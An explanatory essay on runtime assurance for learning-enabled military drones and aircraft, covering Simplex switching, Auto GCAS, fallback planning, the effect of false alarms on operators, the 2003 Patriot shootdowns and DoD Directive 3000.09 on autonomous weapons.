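Runtime assurance appeals to military developers because the safety argument concerns the monitor and the backup, so in principle they could retrain the neural network every week without repeating that argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this separation holds only under certain conditions, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that runtime assurance also adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more targets. They advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

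### Switching while recovery is still possible

Simplex works only if the switch happens while the backup controller can still keep the vehicle safe. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has not yet broken a safety rule, but no controller can prevent a crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the vehicle can stay within the rules indefinitely.

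For a vehicle approaching an obstacle at speed v, with maximum braking a and distance d left, the safe set is

v² / (2a) ≤ d

If the monitor needs a time τ to raise an alarm, the vehicle covers another vτ before it starts to brake, so the condition becomes

vτ + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Suppose the surveillance drone flies at 100 km/h and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 77 metres to stop. A detector that takes 0.97 seconds to raise an alarm, like the one by Ramakrishna and colleagues, adds 27 metres. The drone therefore needs at least 104 metres of clear air ahead whenever it flies at 100 km/h, even when nothing seems wrong. With a slower detector, it would have to fly slower or keep further away from obstacles.

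Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, as in this formula, but for complicated vehicles that may be impossible. The alternative is to simulate the recovery during flight:

1. Predict where the vehicle will be if it carries out the primary controller's next command.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that point.
3. If the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still, allow the command.
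4. Otherwise, use the backup controller's command now.

The last command to pass the check left the vehicle somewhere the backup could still recover it, so a workable recovery is always available. This guarantee depends on the simulation matching reality. Wind, sensor noise and an imperfect vehicle model all weaken it, and longer recoveries are harder to predict. Designers can add a margin or simulate a range of possible paths.

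A system can also be too cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the primary controller can operate only where engineers have certified that the backup works. If this certified region is much smaller than the true safe set, the system switches to the backup too early and too often. Their design for mobile robots enlarges the region by choosing among several backup controllers according to the situation. It kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

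### ASTM F3269

In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, the first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. It describes how to put monitors and recovery functions around a "complex function" that engineers cannot verify by ordinary methods. The original version followed Simplex, and a 2021 revision allowed for filters that adjust commands. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that the aim was for the US aviation regulator to accept monitors built to the standard, so that developers could keep improving the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft.

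The standard also covers aircraft with several recovery functions, which can conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may cross the boundary while it climbs. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

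### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known fielded example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on F-16s in autumn 2014. Here the pilot is the unverified primary controller. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now and compares it with stored terrain heights plus a safety margin. When the path touches the margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

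In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force credits the system with several other saves. These saves are strong evidence that the recovery works, but they do not show how often the system intervenes needlessly or fails to intervene.

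Preventing collisions was the third priority in the system's requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". To avoid doing harm, the automatic recovery must not start during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a supporting subsystem has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it. To avoid interfering, it must not start during landing, and the pilot can turn the system off or choose a smaller safety margin for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

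To define "needless", researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. At 400 knots, an F-16 travels about 310 metres in that time. The designers could set such a narrow limit because they could predict an F-16's recovery accurately. A novelty detector's score, by contrast, does not indicate how much time remains before an error causes harm.

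The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test autonomous flight, has flown with safety pilots as its fallback. In April 2024 DARPA announced that machine-learning agents had flown it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The safety pilots on board could disengage the agents but, according to DARPA, did not have to during the dogfights. In Simplex terms, they could act as monitor, decision logic and backup controller. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to fill these roles, so the flights are weak evidence about how well an automatic fallback would work on one.

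### Physical state and the trustworthiness of the estimate

Auto GCAS monitors physical state, such as altitude, speed and heading, whereas a novelty detector helps judge whether a learned model's estimate can be trusted. A drone high above empty ground is in no immediate danger even if its camera network is producing nonsense, and a drone can be seconds from a collision even when every image resembles the training data.

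A physical-state monitor fails if its inputs come from the model that has gone wrong. In Vanderbilt's braking experiment, heavy rain increased one network's distance error to almost 11 metres. Suppose a Simplex monitor used that network's estimate to protect a car travelling at 95 km/h that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 43.5 metres to stop, so the monitor switches to full braking when the estimated distance falls to 43.5 metres. If the network overestimates the distance by 11 metres, only 32.5 metres remain when braking starts. The car hits the obstacle at about 48 km/h, although the monitor, the switch and the brakes all work as designed.

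Auto GCAS avoids this problem because it uses navigation data and stored terrain heights, which don't depend on a camera network. These inputs can still be wrong, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a failed inertial navigation system could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. Hardware and software integrity tests guard against such failures. In a system that depends on cameras, a novelty detector can do a similar job by marking the state estimate as unfit for use.

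*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) describes the same weakness in more general terms. If a perception model leaves a pedestrian out of its description of a scene, later reasoning can be logically correct but based on a false description. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own. It proposes a version of Simplex that separates capability from authority. Developers can make the learned controller as capable as they like, but its commands take effect only while the assumptions behind them hold. As uncertainty grows, the system could first narrow the range of permitted actions, then block individual commands, and finally hand control to the safe controller.

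Zheng and colleagues would base the decision to switch to a fallback on uncertainty combined with checks on stated assumptions and physical safety limits, not on a standalone anomaly detector. They also stress that a threshold set from test results provides evidence but no guarantee.

Another remedy is to give the monitor a different source of information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component can share design faults, so it favours different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. It applies Simplex to perception, not only to the controls. A radar altimeter or laser scanner could warn a drone about an obstacle that its camera network missed. These sensors help less with identification, because the distance to a vehicle does not show whether it is a tank or an ambulance.

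### The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace used both independent sensors and a novelty check in its demonstration for DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. As with TaxiNet, a neural network used camera images to guide an aircraft along the centreline. The safety system had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it needlessly. According to Cofer's presentation, three monitors estimated the sideways distance from the centreline without using the network:

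- The GPS monitor added up velocity measurements over time. It was the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor found the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrected the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor added up acceleration measurements, starting from the best available estimate. It was the last resort.

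The inertial monitor came last because its position estimate drifts. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt², so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 4.5 metres after 30 seconds. The vision monitor does not drift like this, but it needs a visible line. It also relies on images, so glare or a dirty lens could affect it and the network at the same time.

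A selector used whichever monitor had the highest confidence. A contingency manager then predicted where the aircraft would end up if it braked, and issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to become more certain, so fewer problems ended with the aircraft stopped on a runway. The Collins team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a mathematical proof that the software met them.

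To provoke failures, the team trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and then had to taxi the aircraft at 4 p.m., while another learned only from afternoon images and had to taxi it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The accompanying paper, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), also concludes that the architecture maintained safety despite defects in the network. These demonstrations show that the design can work, but they covered only a few chosen failures, so they can't establish how often the design would miss one.

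The novelty check, a fourth monitor, had a modest role. It assessed whether the network's input was representative of its training data, and its result helped the aircraft return to normal after a temporary slow or halt command. This is a sensible use of an imperfect detector, because a false alarm keeps the aircraft slow for longer than necessary, and after a miss the other monitors still check its position. The arrangement depends on good position measurements from another source. Cofer also questioned a basic assumption of the whole approach, that engineers can always find monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network they protect.

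### Planning so that a fallback always exists

Many systems have no independent replacement for the learned component. If a delivery drone detects obstacles with a single camera-based neural network and that network fails, the drone cannot switch to another sensor and carry on. Landing immediately may be no safer, because there could be a road below. Sinha and colleagues (2023) therefore change how the drone flies before the network fails, so that it always has a fallback it can carry out without the network.

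They begin by defining a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe using only its remaining sensors. For the delivery drone, this could be every state in which it sits motionless on suitable ground. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. Estimate the drone's position with the network, and assume that the error is within a stated limit.
2. Plan two sequences of commands. One continues the mission. The other reaches the recovery set within a fixed time without using the network, whatever the wind does within known limits.
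3. Require both plans to start with the same command.
4. Carry out that command. If there is no alarm, plan again. If there is an alarm, continue with the fallback plan from the previous round.

The method works because the first command is shared. Once the drone carries it out, it has completed the first step of a valid fallback, so it always has one to continue if an alarm occurs.

The researchers tested this on a simulated drone that had to cross a strip of ground where landing was forbidden, such as a busy road. The drone kept a landing place available on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a fallback that reached the far side. A comparison system looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed and came down in the forbidden strip. In another test, vision failed while the drone was landing. The drone climbed away when using the new method, but crashed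 when using a planner that assumed vision would always work. Both tests used a perfect failure detector, so they are evidence only for the planning method.

Sinha and colleagues tested planning and detection together on the simulated taxiing aircraft described earlier, whose network had learned from 40,000 images. The detector used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, the fallback was to brake to a stop, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. After 100 calibration runs, they carried out 900 test runs in varied weather with the permitted risk set to 10%, and observed no violations of the safety limits. More than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, but the other stops may have been unnecessary.

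The guarantee behind these results extends the earlier bound on missed failures to the safety of the aircraft, and allows for changed conditions:

P(safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV

where δ is the risk setting and n is the number of failures in the calibration runs. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the failures on the mission differ from those in calibration. With 49 recorded failures, δ = 0.08 and no change in conditions, the chance of staying safe is at least 90%. If TV were 0.3, the guarantee would fall to 60%. Nobody can calculate TV before the mission, so on unfamiliar ground the formula mainly shows what engineers are assuming.

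The method also assumes that the remaining sensors stay accurate, but an opponent who blinds a camera may jam GPS too. It has no way to resume the mission after an alarm, which is acceptable for an aircraft that can wait on a taxiway for a tow but less so for a drone that has landed behind enemy lines.

### Safe states for drones, vessels and weapons

Hobbs and colleagues give standard examples of safe end states. A ground vehicle or helicopter can come to rest, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle. These states are safe in the sense that the vehicle can remain in them without hitting anything. They may not be safe when there is an opponent, as the examples below show.

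| Platform | Possible fallback | What it requires | Military danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multirotor drone | Land | Clear ground below | Capture of the drone and its data |
| Fixed-wing drone | Circle or fly home | Fuel and working navigation | Exposure to air defences, or revealing the launch site |
| Surface vessel | Stop | Room to drift | Collision, boarding or seizure |
| Undersea vehicle | Surface | Clear water above | Revealing its position |
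| Weapon before launch | Hold fire | Time to reassess | An incoming attack gets through |
| Weapon in flight | Divert or self-destruct | Enough control and a safe area | Harm to people where it comes down |

The best fallback can change during a mission. Returning home may be sensible just after launch but impossible an hour later because too little fuel remains. Planners could specify a fallback for each phase and check that the platform can still reach it, as Sinha and colleagues' method does for landing sites. They should also check that the fallback doesn't need the component that failed. For example, a drone that navigates by comparing camera images with a map can't use that method to fly home once its camera network becomes unreliable.

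An opponent can also exploit an automatic fallback. If an unusual pattern on a roof makes every passing drone land, the opponent can collect drones without shooting at them. A milder response, such as climbing or leaving the area, may then be safer than landing.

The response should also match the function that has become unreliable. Hobbs and colleagues describe nested designs with separate monitors for the functions that stabilise the aircraft, guide it, check its route and assign its tasks. If the surveillance drone's classifier flags a strange vehicle, the drone can withhold the target label and keep flying normally. The sensitive setting produces 134 such flags per sortie, so a drone that landed or turned back at each one would be useless. A network that steers the drone around obstacles needs a stronger response, because flying on despite its errors would be unsafe.

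### Avoiding rapid switching

A system that switches whenever a score crosses a threshold can flip back and forth many times a second. If the threshold is 10 and successive frames score 9.8, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.2, the controller changes at every frame. Engineers call this chatter, and it can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the vehicle's motion jerky. Rapid switching can also destabilise a vehicle that would be stable under either controller alone.

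Filters that adjust commands are one possible remedy for chatter. Hobbs and colleagues say that these filters eliminate chatter by producing smooth changes, whereas Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of safety filters. Engineers therefore have to test each design on the vehicle that will use it. A filter also needs a trustworthy state estimate to work out which commands are safe, so it cannot replace a fallback when perception has failed.

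A simpler remedy is to make leaving the fallback harder than entering it, which engineers call hysteresis. The system might enter the fallback at a score of 10 and leave only when the score drops below 8. It can also latch, staying in the fallback until it meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS latches until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, while other systems wait for a person to reset them.

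The release condition has to suit the detector's false alarm rate. Suppose a system returns to normal after 100 consecutive unflagged frames, which takes five seconds at 20 frames a second. If the detector falsely flags 1% of familiar frames, and these errors are independent, the average wait after conditions return to normal is about nine seconds. At 5%, the average wait is nearly three minutes. Errors tend to cluster in neighbouring frames, so real waits would differ, but a strict release rule combined with a sensitive threshold can keep a healthy system in its fallback for a long time.

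The kind of backup controller a platform needs also depends on how long the fallback may have to last. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and quickly return control, from reversionary controllers, which finish the task in a simpler way. A recovery controller suits a few seconds of glare. If a drone's camera network was trained on summer images and it snows for a week, the detector may never allow a return to normal control. The drone then needs a reversionary controller that can complete a useful part of the mission without the network.

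## What false alarms do to operators

When the surveillance drone withholds a label, an operator usually has to identify the object. The operator gets 134 alerts per sortie at the sensitive setting, of which 36 (27%) are correct, and about 44 at the strict setting, of which 24 (55%) are correct.

Adding drones leaves these percentages unchanged but multiplies the alerts. Suppose a sortie lasts two hours and each alert takes 20 seconds to check. If alerts arrive at random, the average wait before the operator gets to a new one is

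wait = 20 seconds × ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that checking takes up.

| Drones | Setting | Alerts in two hours | Operator's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict | 44 | 12% | 1 s |
| 1 | Sensitive | 134 | 37% | 6 s |
| 2 | Strict | 87 | 24% | 3 s |
| 2 | Sensitive | 268 | 74% | 29 s |
| 4 | Strict | 174 | 48% | 9 s |
| 4 | Sensitive | 536 | 149% | Keeps growing |

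On the sensitive setting, even three drones produce alerts faster than one person can check them. The operator has to skip some without knowing which ones matter. The table assumes that the operator can spend the whole sortie on alerts, with no radio calls to answer or routes to change.

### Why rare events make most alerts false

As novel inputs become rarer, a smaller share of alerts are correct. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same effect in cars. Collisions are so rare that most warnings can be false even when the system has a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate.

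If 0.2% of objects were novel instead of 2%, 3.5% of the drone's alerts would be correct on the sensitive setting and 11% on the strict one. A crew that had learned to trust the detector in a busy area would then find that most alerts were false.

A better detector helps less than one might expect. If 2% of objects are novel, the drone would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2% to catch 90% of them and have 90% of its alerts be correct. That is roughly 25 times lower than the rate on the sensitive setting. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a study of imperfect alerting, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

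### Ignoring alerts and checking during silence

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is doing other work while the alarm is silent. An operator with poor compliance answers alerts late or ignores them. An operator who relies too much on the alarm never looks at unflagged objects and so never finds the ones the detector missed, while one who relies on it too little keeps rechecking unflagged objects and neglects other tasks.

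In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct, and reliance on how often the absence of an alert is correct. Nearly all the objects the drone leaves unflagged are familiar. On the sensitive setting, 4 of 1,866 are novel, and on the strict setting, 16 of 1,956. Few operators would keep checking unflagged objects at random for long, because they would have to look at about 120 to find one miss on the strict setting and about 470 on the sensitive one.

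In practice, false alarms damage both compliance and reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Failures occurred in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that spoke a word at each failure. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students what kind of error to expect.

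| Aid | Average time to report a failure | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| False alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the students told failures from normal readings, and higher is better. Students using the aid that raised false alarms did worse than students with no aid. That aid's alert precision was 56%, almost the same as the drone's on its strict setting.

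These students still heeded the aid and eventually agreed with 93% of its correct alerts, but their slow responses suggest that they rechecked the gauge first. Their checking was unreliable, as they also accepted 35% of the false alarms. But students whose aid only missed failures responded to its alerts in 0.37 seconds, since they knew its alerts were never false.

The false alarms also affected what students did when the aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. But their tracking error before any alert averaged 243, compared with about 100 to 130 in the groups with no aid or a perfect one. The aid that missed failures also hurt tracking, with an average error of 182, and the difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated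 UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, similarly found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes towards the instruments the alarm monitored and away from their other tasks.

Dixon and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and so come to regard the whole system as unreliable. The experiment had only about eight students per group, and failures were far more common than novel objects are for the drone. The screen also flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right. A drone operator may never find out whether a flagged vehicle was really new, so the operator's trust in the detector may have little to do with its record.

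### False alarms that are easy to check

Another experiment found that misses harmed some tasks more than false alarms did. Chen and Barnes ran it in 2012, and it is reprinted in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013). Forty people each supervised four simulated ground robots while looking for armed insurgents in the robots' video. A software assistant called RoboLeader proposed new routes when the robots had to avoid or investigate an area. For some participants it also proposed unnecessary changes (false alarms), and for others it failed to propose necessary ones (misses). It was right either 60% or 90% of the time.

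On average, participants found about 84% of the insurgents when RoboLeader gave false alarms and 59% when it missed events. But they answered about 35% of the questions about the overall situation correctly when it missed events, compared with 20% when it gave false alarms, presumably because the misses meant they had to watch the map themselves.

The results probably differ from those of the student experiment because of how much work each error caused. Participants could recognise an unnecessary route change by glancing at the map, where every real event had a coloured icon. After a miss, they had to notice the problem themselves and draw a new route by hand. There were also twice as many real events in the trials with misses. In the student experiment, however, checking the gauge took mental arithmetic. Checking a novelty alert on a blurred vehicle seen from above is probably more like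 checking the gauge than the icon.

Chen and Barnes also cite a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which combined many earlier studies and estimated that an imperfect aid was worse than none when its reliability was below about 70%. This threshold can't be compared with the drone's alert precision of 27% or 55%, so it doesn't show that the crew should switch the detector off. Reliability in these experiments meant the share of all trials or events on which the aid was right, including those where it correctly stayed silent. By that measure, the drone's detector is 95% reliable on the sensitive setting and 98% on the strict one. A detector that never raised a flag would also be 98% reliable, because 98% of objects are familiar. The 70% threshold is therefore of little use for judging alarms for rare events, and high overall reliability is almost no evidence that operators will trust a detector.

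### One person supervising many robots

Operators can supervise less well when they have more robots, even if the software makes no mistakes. In another experiment by Chen and Barnes, 30 people supervised both four and eight robots, some with a version of RoboLeader that was always right and some without it. Participants found about 76% of targets with four robots and 62% with eight. They answered just under half of the questions about the situation correctly with four robots, and about a quarter with eight. RoboLeader, which planned routes while the participants looked for targets, shortened missions by about three minutes but did not significantly improve target detection.

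*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from a much larger trial. The trial studied two trained commanders during the last field exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA program on swarms in cities, at an Army training site in Kentucky in November 2021. In most of the main shifts, one commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed between 81 and 93 real ground and air vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones. Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, speech and background noise. It classed about 3% of the estimates (377 of 12,181) as overload.

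Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. Their commanders could manage so many vehicles because they gave orders to groups, such as "surveil this building", and the vehicles worked out the details. Drones with low batteries arranged their own replacements. But of the 127 overload estimates on the day important visitors came, 70 fell within the first 35 minutes, when the visitors were watching and the commander was launching as many vehicles as possible. For visual workload, the component most relevant to checking images, the researchers used average values from a model rather than measurements.

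More importantly for novelty alerts, the "enemies" and "civilians" in the exercise were printed markers that the vehicles' software could read easily, so the commanders did not have to decide whether an odd-looking truck was a launcher. If 100 vehicles each had the surveillance drone's detector, the commander would receive about 36 alerts a minute on the strict setting and about 112 on the sensitive one. The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots, but not that one person can also check their uncertain identifications.

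### One minute to decide

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The shootdowns show how crews can treat a machine's warning when they have very little time, although Patriot had no novelty detector. It compared radar tracks with the flight profiles of known threats and did not check whether a track was unlike anything in its design data.

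The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. The Patriot crew's display marked the Tornado as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for them. The criteria for this label were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The aircraft also did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, most likely because of a power failure that its crew could not see.

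The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They also lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

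John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Then radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but in automatic mode this allowed the system to fire. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The human check failed because the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot.

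According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The base-rate argument applies here too, because with so many chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, even a very low error rate could lead to a shootdown. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units, nine of them against real missiles, which is a precision of 82%. That is much higher than the drone's precision and would be excellent for deciding which images an analyst should check, but the Army rightly considered it unacceptable for firing.

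The Patriot crews' mistake was trusting alarms too much. Tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley's 2007 report found that operator training had not covered this. Reducing false alarms therefore solves only part of the problem, because crews may stop checking alerts that are nearly always right, or that they believe are.

Regaining awareness also takes time. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley points to considerable evidence that people who have been watching an automated system are slower to notice a problem and take longer to resume control. The time this takes varies with the task, so developers need to measure it with real crews and include it in a time budget:

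time available ≥ detection delay + wait for the operator + time to regain awareness + time to check and act

With two drones on the sensitive setting, a one-second detection delay, a 29-second wait and a 20-second check add up to 50 seconds, not counting the time the operator needs to regain awareness and act. A drone at 100 km/h covers 1.4 km in those 50 seconds. An operator alert may be suitable for identifying a parked vehicle, but it is too slow to prevent a collision. Earlier warnings give people more time, but Jones notes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that they also cause more unnecessary alerts, which reduce trust.

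The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. But more control can cause delays when time is short. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch, which Hawley says is often impractical against ballistic missiles. The Army also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them how to question the system's classifications. But training didn't get much longer, and about ten years after the war DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, still judged it inadequate for complex engagements. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley reports that similar errors kept occurring in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

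### Designing alerts that people can handle

Grouping repeated flags on one object into a single alert is a simple way to reduce the load. The drone's rates so far have been per object, but a detector that scores every frame has many chances to raise a false flag. If it scores each familiar object in ten frames, with an independent 5% chance of a false flag in each, 40% of familiar objects will be flagged at least once. If the system alerts the operator only after three flags in ten frames, about 1% of familiar objects will cause an alert. The improvement will be smaller in practice, because an unusual-looking truck of a familiar type may be flagged in every frame.

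The system can also group flags by cause. If fog makes 30 vehicles look strange within a minute, one message about the fog is more useful than 30 about vehicles. But one of the 30 may really be new, so the operator should be able to open the group and see which objects have the highest scores.

Graded alerts separate strong evidence from weak. The drone could mark objects above the strict threshold as urgent and those between the two thresholds as advisory. Each sortie would then produce about 44 urgent alerts, 55% of them correct, and 90 advisory alerts, 12 of them (13%) correct. A busy operator could handle the urgent alerts first and review the advisory ones later.

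However, people may not make good use of the extra information. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave participants a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid was accurate, with a d′ of 3, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 98% under the bell-curve model used earlier. Participants still performed poorly with it, combining its advice with their own judgement much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. Grades therefore need testing with the crews who will use them.

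The order of alerts also matters. In *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) studied a queue that showed operators one alarm at a time, quickest to resolve first. That order keeps a queue short when all alarms are equally important. In target identification, it could put an easy check on a farm truck ahead of a difficult one on an ambulance that the classifier has labelled a tank, so sorting by possible harm would be safer.

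Showing why an input was flagged can shorten each check. The display could place the object beside the most similar training images, or show that the whole scene is unfamiliar, not just the vehicle. If this cut the average check from 20 seconds to 5, four drones on the sensitive setting would take up 37% of the operator's time instead of 149%. For the Tornado, a display might have shown that the track fitted only a generic profile and matched no missile that Iraq was known to have. But an explanation can also mislead: if the network's features can't distinguish a launcher from a truck, the most similar training images will all be trucks, and the operator may dismiss a correct alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that interfaces contribute to misplaced trust even among highly trained users such as pilots.

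Handling low-stakes flags automatically would probably reduce interruptions the most. When the detector flags an object that the drone would otherwise have labelled a civilian car, the drone can withhold the label, save the image and carry on. It needs to interrupt the operator only if the uncertain label could lead to an attack or change the route. If one flag in ten met that test, the sensitive setting would produce about 13 interruptions per sortie instead of 134, and the detector would still catch as many novel objects. If the operator doesn't respond in time, the drone should keep withholding the label rather than treat the lack of response as approval.

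This filter relies on the classifier's label, which is least trustworthy for novel objects. If the classifier mislabels a new missile launcher as a lorry, the image would be saved without an alert. Analysts therefore have to review the saved images after the flight, soon enough to warn the next crew.

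## The requirement to terminate an engagement or seek operator input

An operator may be too busy to answer an alert, or out of radio contact when it comes. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (latest public version 2023), covers part of this problem. It sets policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and on semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a weapon should complete each engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intend, and within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

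The directive does not cover the surveillance drone in the running example because the drone is unarmed. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original directive, says in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the directive, that the same is true of surveillance drones in general. The directive would cover the same classifier on an armed drone, because it defines semi-autonomous weapons to include software that identifies targets and cues them to an operator. This boundary is awkward because a wrong label from an unarmed drone can also lead to a strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right, and that the definition should include it.

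### How the 2023 text differs from the original

The Department of Defense first issued the policy as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The table compares the passages on terminating an engagement or seeking operator input.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | "ensure" the weapon behaves as required | "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
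| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | Terminate, or "seek" operator input | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input |
| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No specific rule |
| Feedback to operators on system status | "traceable" | "transparent" |
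| Monitoring for changed conditions after fielding | No specific rule | Required |

Scharre calls "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will always stop when it should. But the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient, which greatly affects how much testing is needed. To be 95% confident that a weapon misses fewer than 1% of breaches, testers would need 299 independent trials without a miss. After 30 trials without a miss, they could be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 9.5%. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but gives no figures.

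Another change of verb, from "seek" in 2012 to "obtain" in 2023, makes the rule stricter. A weapon could seek input just by sending a request, but it must receive a reply to obtain it. The 2012 text also said "before continuing", so a weapon that asked and then attacked without waiting would probably have broken either version, but the 2023 wording leaves less room for argument.

The wider list of limits matters most for novelty detection. According to Scharre, the new wording means the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, and it leaves open the possibility of other constraints. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told Breaking Defense when the revision came out that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

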